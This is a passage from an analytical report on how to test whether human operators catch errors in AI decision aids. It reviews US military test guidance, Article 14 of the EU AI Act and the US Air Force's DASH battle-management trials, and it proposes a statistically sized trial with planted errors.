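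Such a trial needs many reviewers because each one sees few faults. To have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%, evaluators need about 100 planted faults at each level of load. With two faults per reviewer, that takes somewhat more than 50 reviewers per level, because one person's two results are related. A company that already uses automated review should run the trial both with and without it. Otherwise it may credit its developers with catching faults that the software had pointed out to them.

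## Test guidance for the operator and the US Air Force's battle-management trials

Official rules and guidance for suppliers of military and high-risk civilian systems now mention trust, teamwork and even automation bias, but evaluators must still work out most of the measurement themselves. Similarly, the published results of the US Air Force's recent trials of AI planning tools compare people with machines but include almost nothing about how accurate people are when they use the machines.

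### US guidance for testers

US military testing has two broad stages. Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design, and operational testing shows whether ordinary units can carry out their missions with the resulting system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In 2025, the department published two guidebooks that offer advice on developmental testing.

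The first, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), describes testing of human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human–machine teaming as critical to avoiding expensive redesign. Human-systems integration means fitting a system to the people who will use it, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a test framework for it in 2024. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. A tester could follow the guidebook by measuring trust with a questionnaire, but the students' stated trust predicted little about what they did when supervising simulated drones.

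The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically and independently, such as uncrewed vehicles. It assumes that no operator is in continuous control, so responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The guidebook has sections on trust and on measuring the performance of human–autonomy teams, but it describes the department's measures for such teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

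It also excludes decision aids that do not physically act. It covers a drone swarm but not a program that recommends a battle plan, although an officer who approves a bad plan can do as much damage as a faulty drone. Testers of such a program have to rely on the first guidebook and the manual.

Neither stage of testing solves the problem, because operators' habits change after a system enters service. The radiologists who gradually stopped rejecting an AI's positive findings are one example. In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue that testing must involve human users throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for systems that require monitoring after deployment.

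### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system (termed "automation bias" in the article), especially when it gives recommendations.

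Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since training people about it did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka and colleagues' research. Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch, so a supplier might try to meet the awareness requirement with a page in the manual. Another article requires suppliers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance. The act does not require the overseers' catch rate to be one of those metrics, though a conscientious supplier could include it.

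The article is strictest about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss 16%. But people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistakes. If the second person misses 80% of the false matches the first missed, 32% get through, twice as many as a supplier might expect by assuming independence.

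These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

| | US guidebooks of 2025 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive limits | Testing of human-systems integration is "critical", but workload and fatigue have no headings of their own | Overseers must be able to monitor the system; no limit on their workload |
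| Bias | Testing of calibrated trust is "critical" | Names automation bias; does not mention rejecting good advice |
| Culture | No heading | Not mentioned |
| Force | Advice | Law, for civilian systems only |

Culture is the largest gap in the guidance. Under the EU act, suppliers must consider the knowledge, experience and training that users are likely to have, which would cover some of the differences between Chien's three groups of students. But they don't have to check whether a result from one country's users applies to another's. Article 14 also treats the power to override as a safeguard but includes no warning that overseers can make a good system worse by overriding it too often.

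### Two-week sprints in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They cover the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. The service has divided command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In each of the first three sprints, software teams spent about two weeks building tools for one of these decisions and testing them with battle managers in simulations. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, combined three decisions.

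| Trial | Task for the software | Main published result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible against a target or other object | Teams decided about seven times as fast |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons and supporting forces | Machines made recommendations 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Best machine 97% viable, people 48% |
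| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One captain's team completed five or six taskings in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Ambiguous problems with trade-offs | Operators gained mental capacity, according to the lead researcher; no scores |

Speed is the hardest of these results to interpret, because the ratio depends on what the Air Force counts. After DASH 2, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group behind the trials, said the machines had made recommendations 16 times as fast. Major General Robert Claude gave different figures for the same trial in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. By those figures, the software was about 120 times as fast for the whole set and 400 times as fast for each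 plan. None of the three ratios includes the time a person needs to check the plans.

Checking the tools' solutions would take far longer than generating them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to look at 6,000. The tools ranked their recommendations, so an operator would read only the first few. The share of viable solutions near the top of the list matters much more than the share among all 6,000, but the published figures don't separate the two.

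The errors are also difficult to spot. General Claude said that not all the machines' plans in DASH 2 were viable, and Breaking Defense gives the example of a failure to choose the right sensor for the weather. Ohlund said the software's error rates were about the same as people's. He added that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%, which is a good result for two weeks of programming. Even at equal error rates, the software's errors could be more dangerous, because planners may know where their own plans are weak, while someone who receives a finished plan has to find the weak point first.

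### The best machine and typical people

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that people in DASH 3 typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. AI systems took less than one minute, and the best of them reached 97%. Ohlund described the machines as up to 90% faster. Cutting 19 minutes to less than one would save about 95% of the time, so Ohlund's figure must come from a different comparison.

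Seven software teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force. The 97% is the score of the best team's tool, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the top scorer after the trial overstates how good it is, even if the competitors differ only by luck. Suppose seven tools each produce viable plans 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The top score will be about 90% on average. If seven human crews are each right 48% of the time and are scored the same way, the top crew will average about 60%.

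Luck of this kind is far too small to explain the whole difference between 48% and 97%, and the best tool may well have been much better than the human crews. A buyer would still want the average score for all seven tools, the score of the best crew, and a second test of the winning tool on new problems.

Ohlund listed several other reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial also used unclassified approximations of the networks and data that the operators knew. The 48% therefore describes stressed people working outside their speciality,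 and experienced planners doing familiar work might score much higher.

The 97% also depended on human work. The company behind the best tool had converted the briefing documents and spreadsheets into a form its software could use. The "under one minute" figure presumably excludes this preparation, which someone would have to repeat whenever the weapons data or the commander's instructions changed.

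People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well particular missiles and jammers worked. People often forgot or misremembered it, while the best software retained everything. Overcoming this cognitive limit is a good reason to use a computer. But part of the benefit might come from having the facts at hand, without any AI-generated plan. The Air Force could test this by giving another group of people the same data in a searchable table and having them plan without AI.

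### What the trials measured about teams

DASH 1 comes closest to isolating the team. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without machine help, then faced similar scenarios with the software. With it, the team's average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions.

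Only the first of these results is clearly about people and machines together. The error comparison, in which machine errors were "on par with human error", is between people alone and machines alone. Everyone worked without the tools first, so some of the gain in speed may be due to practice. Half of the crews should have started with the tools, which would have required only a different timetable.

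Accounts of the later trials also report speed but not the share of the team's final decisions that were right. An airman in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that a task that took his team about ten minutes without AI went much faster with it. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose MASH team first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and a week later completed five or six in that time. During that week, the team also practised while developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments.

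Wrong recommendations occurred in the trials, but the official accounts of DASH 3, MASH and the July 2026 sprint do not mention any that testers planted deliberately. When testers plant an error, they know exactly what the operator should have noticed. Without planted errors, they can hardly distinguish a crew that accepts 97 good plans and three bad ones from a crew that would accept anything.

The Department of War reported that the 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, gathered data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) shows Air Force specialists analysing such data in July 2026. It also reports that Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, concluded that a well-designed team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. The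 article gives no workload scores with her conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how large the relief was or whether it lasted through a busy session.

A tool that makes each task easier may not reduce the operator's workload per hour. Sochia's team went from one tasking every 50 to 60 minutes to one roughly every ten. If commanders respond to faster tools by assigning more work, the operator will be as busy as before and have a fraction of the time to examine each plan. A tester would need to record workload at the pace commanders intend to use.

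The rise in trust that Henley reports from DASH 3 is weak evidence of good teamwork. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said they increased her trust. She seems to have meant that the plans were sound drafts that needed finishing, which is a sensible way to use them. But the parts that need finishing may be the ones an operator knows least about. In DASH 2, a staff sergeant said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. Operators like him could benefit most from recommendations outside their speciality, but they are also the least likely to notice errors in them.

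### How an operator could lower a 97% score

Frost told the Dayton Daily News that human–machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, such teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, especially where the AI was stronger than the person, as the best tool was in DASH 3.

Battle planning also differs from the two-option tasks behind the team-accuracy formula, because someone who rejects a bad plan still needs a replacement, which may also fail. Suppose operators accept 95% of good plans, reject 60% of bad ones and replace every rejected plan with their own, which is viable 48% of the time.

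| Share of viable plans | Tool like the weaker one in DASH 2 | Tool like the best one in DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 70% | 97% |
| Plans accepted and viable | 66.5% | 92.2% |
| Viable replacements for rejected plans | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| Team | 77% | 95% |

The same operators improve the weaker tool and make the better one slightly worse. Even if they rejected every bad plan and no good ones, they could raise the better tool only from 97% to 98.4%, because half of their replacements would fail. The example understates what operators could achieve, because they could pick the machine's second-ranked plan or repair the single fault they had found instead of writing their own plan. It also treats every bad plan as equally harmful, whereas a commander might accept a few more weak plans to catch one that would kill civilians or friendly troops.

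MASH adds a further difficulty by linking three tools. If each is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right in about 91% of cases (0.97³). At 90% each, the figure falls to 73%. An operator who sees only the finished plan may struggle to notice that the first tool misjudged the target, because the later steps will be consistent with the mistake. Evaluators should therefore plant some errors at the first step and record whether operators catch them there, later or not at all.

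### The officers' case

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six industry tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. General Claude expected a human to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an official press release about the same trial.

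They mainly argue that battle managers already have more information than they can handle. General Claude called sitting at a battle manager's screen eye-opening. A correct plan that comes slowly can be useless if the target has moved, and a commander with several workable options can adapt when one fails. Stassis (2026) reports in *‘Let the AI do it’* that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, went further, claiming that machines can sometimes outperform human operators.

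The sprints also help the Air Force decide what to buy. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts them, told DefenseScoop that the results let the service specify exactly what it wants instead of waiting for a supplier to guess. This purpose is reasonable and explains much of the sprints' design, in which developers sit behind the operators and fix faults overnight. That arrangement will produce better software, but it also makes it impossible to tell how the tool would perform with a crew that has never met the developers.

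By May 2026 the software had advanced faster than the published evidence about its users. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis of the MASH data was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He also said that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and instead packages options for a general. The general is in principle a second check, but could accept machine-written options without checking them, as officers on the Vincennes did with their colleagues' reports.

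Ohlund says the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but much harder to score, because experts may disagree about whether a plan is good. Planted errors become more useful in these trials, since experts who cannot agree on the best plan can still agree that an aircraft does not have enough fuel to get home.

### A test plan for a battle-planning aid

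To test whether a finished planning aid is fit for use, a buyer can compare the plans made by crews using their usual equipment, by the machine alone, and by crews using the machine. All three face problems of the same difficulty. Crews never see the same problem twice, and half of them start with the machine. Judges score the final plans without knowing who or what produced them. The supplier can train the crews beforehand, but must then leave the room and stop changing the software.

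The number of plans the buyer needs depends on how close the results are likely to be. For two success rates, r₁ and r₂, a standard approximation is

Plans needed on each side = 7.84 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Success rates | Plans on each side |
|---|---|---|
| People alone against the best machine | 48% and 97% | About 10 |
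| Weaker machine against its team | 70% and 77% | About 620 |
| Best machine against its team | 97% and 95% | About 1,500 |

The comparison the Air Force published needs by far the fewest plans. Ten plans a side is too few for the approximation to be exact, but a small trial could certainly reveal a gap that wide. Finding out whether the operator improves or worsens a good machine's plans takes about 150 times as many. Software can generate 1,500 plans in minutes, but crews have to review the same number, and judges have to score both sets.

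A buyer can learn more from fewer plans by planting errors in some of them. The test proposed here puts a serious but subtle fault into one plan in 20, such as a sensor that cannot see through the forecast cloud. Crews work at two loads, four and eight plans an hour. If a proper review takes six minutes, these occupy 40% and 80% of a crew's time, which is below and above the rough 70% limit for drone operators. After each session, the crew fills in a workload questionnaire, and the software records how long they looked at each plan.

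To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% at the lower load to 40% at the higher one, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.20² = 94 planted errors at each level

or about 100, as for the code reviewers. One crew's results are again related, so the buyer multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per crew and ρ is how alike one crew's results are. With five errors per crew and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The buyer therefore needs 140 errors at each level, or 28 crews who each see five.

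At an error rate of one in 20, it takes 100 plans to observe five errors. Each crew spends 25 hours on those plans at the lower load and 12.5 hours at the higher, and the whole trial takes 1,050 crew-hours. The next table shows how many more crew-hours the trial needs if the buyer wants errors to be as rare as they would be with a better machine.

| Share of plans with an error | Plans at each level | Crew-hours for both levels |
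|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2,800 | 1,050 |
| 3 in 100, as with the best machine in DASH 3 | About 4,700 | 1,750 |
| 1 in 100 | 14,000 | 5,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 140,000 | 52,500 |

The test in the last row would occupy all 28 crews for about a working year, so buyers will nearly always have to plant errors more often than they naturally occur. To check whether this makes crews more watchful, the buyer can give another group plans with errors in one of every ten, at the higher load, which takes only 175 hours. If this group catches a much larger share of the errors, the catch rate depends on how common errors are, and the rate in service will probably be lower than either result.

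The crews should come from the units and nations that will use the aid, with at least two units from each country. DASH 3 included American, Canadian and British operators, but Henley's account does not give separate results for each nationality. With 28 crews, 14 from each of two countries, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more in catch rates at a given load. A buyer who needs to rule out a smaller difference would need more crews.

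Before the trial, the buyer should also decide what result is good enough. Suppose crews must catch at least half of the planted errors at the higher load. With 28 crews, the margin of error is about ten points, so the buyer can be reasonably sure they meet that standard only if they catch at least 60% in the trial. The buyer must also set a minimum for how many good plans crews accept. If crews pass at four plans an hour and fail at eight, the buyer can limit the pace or add a second reviewer. If they fail at both, slowing the work will not be enough, and the supplier may have to make the aid's reasons easier to check.

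The buyer should repeat the trial after six months of regular use, with new problems and at the same error rate. Crews should again plan some missions without the aid, to show whether they have lost any skill. Repeating the trial doubles the total crew time to 2,100 hours.

Armed forces can spread later tests over exercises that crews would attend anyway. If 50 crews each spend two hours a month reviewing eight plans an hour, and one plan in 20 contains a planted error, the crews will together see 40 errors a month, or 140 in three and a half months. The exercise network would have to be separate from the operational one so that nobody could mistake a faulty plan for a real order.
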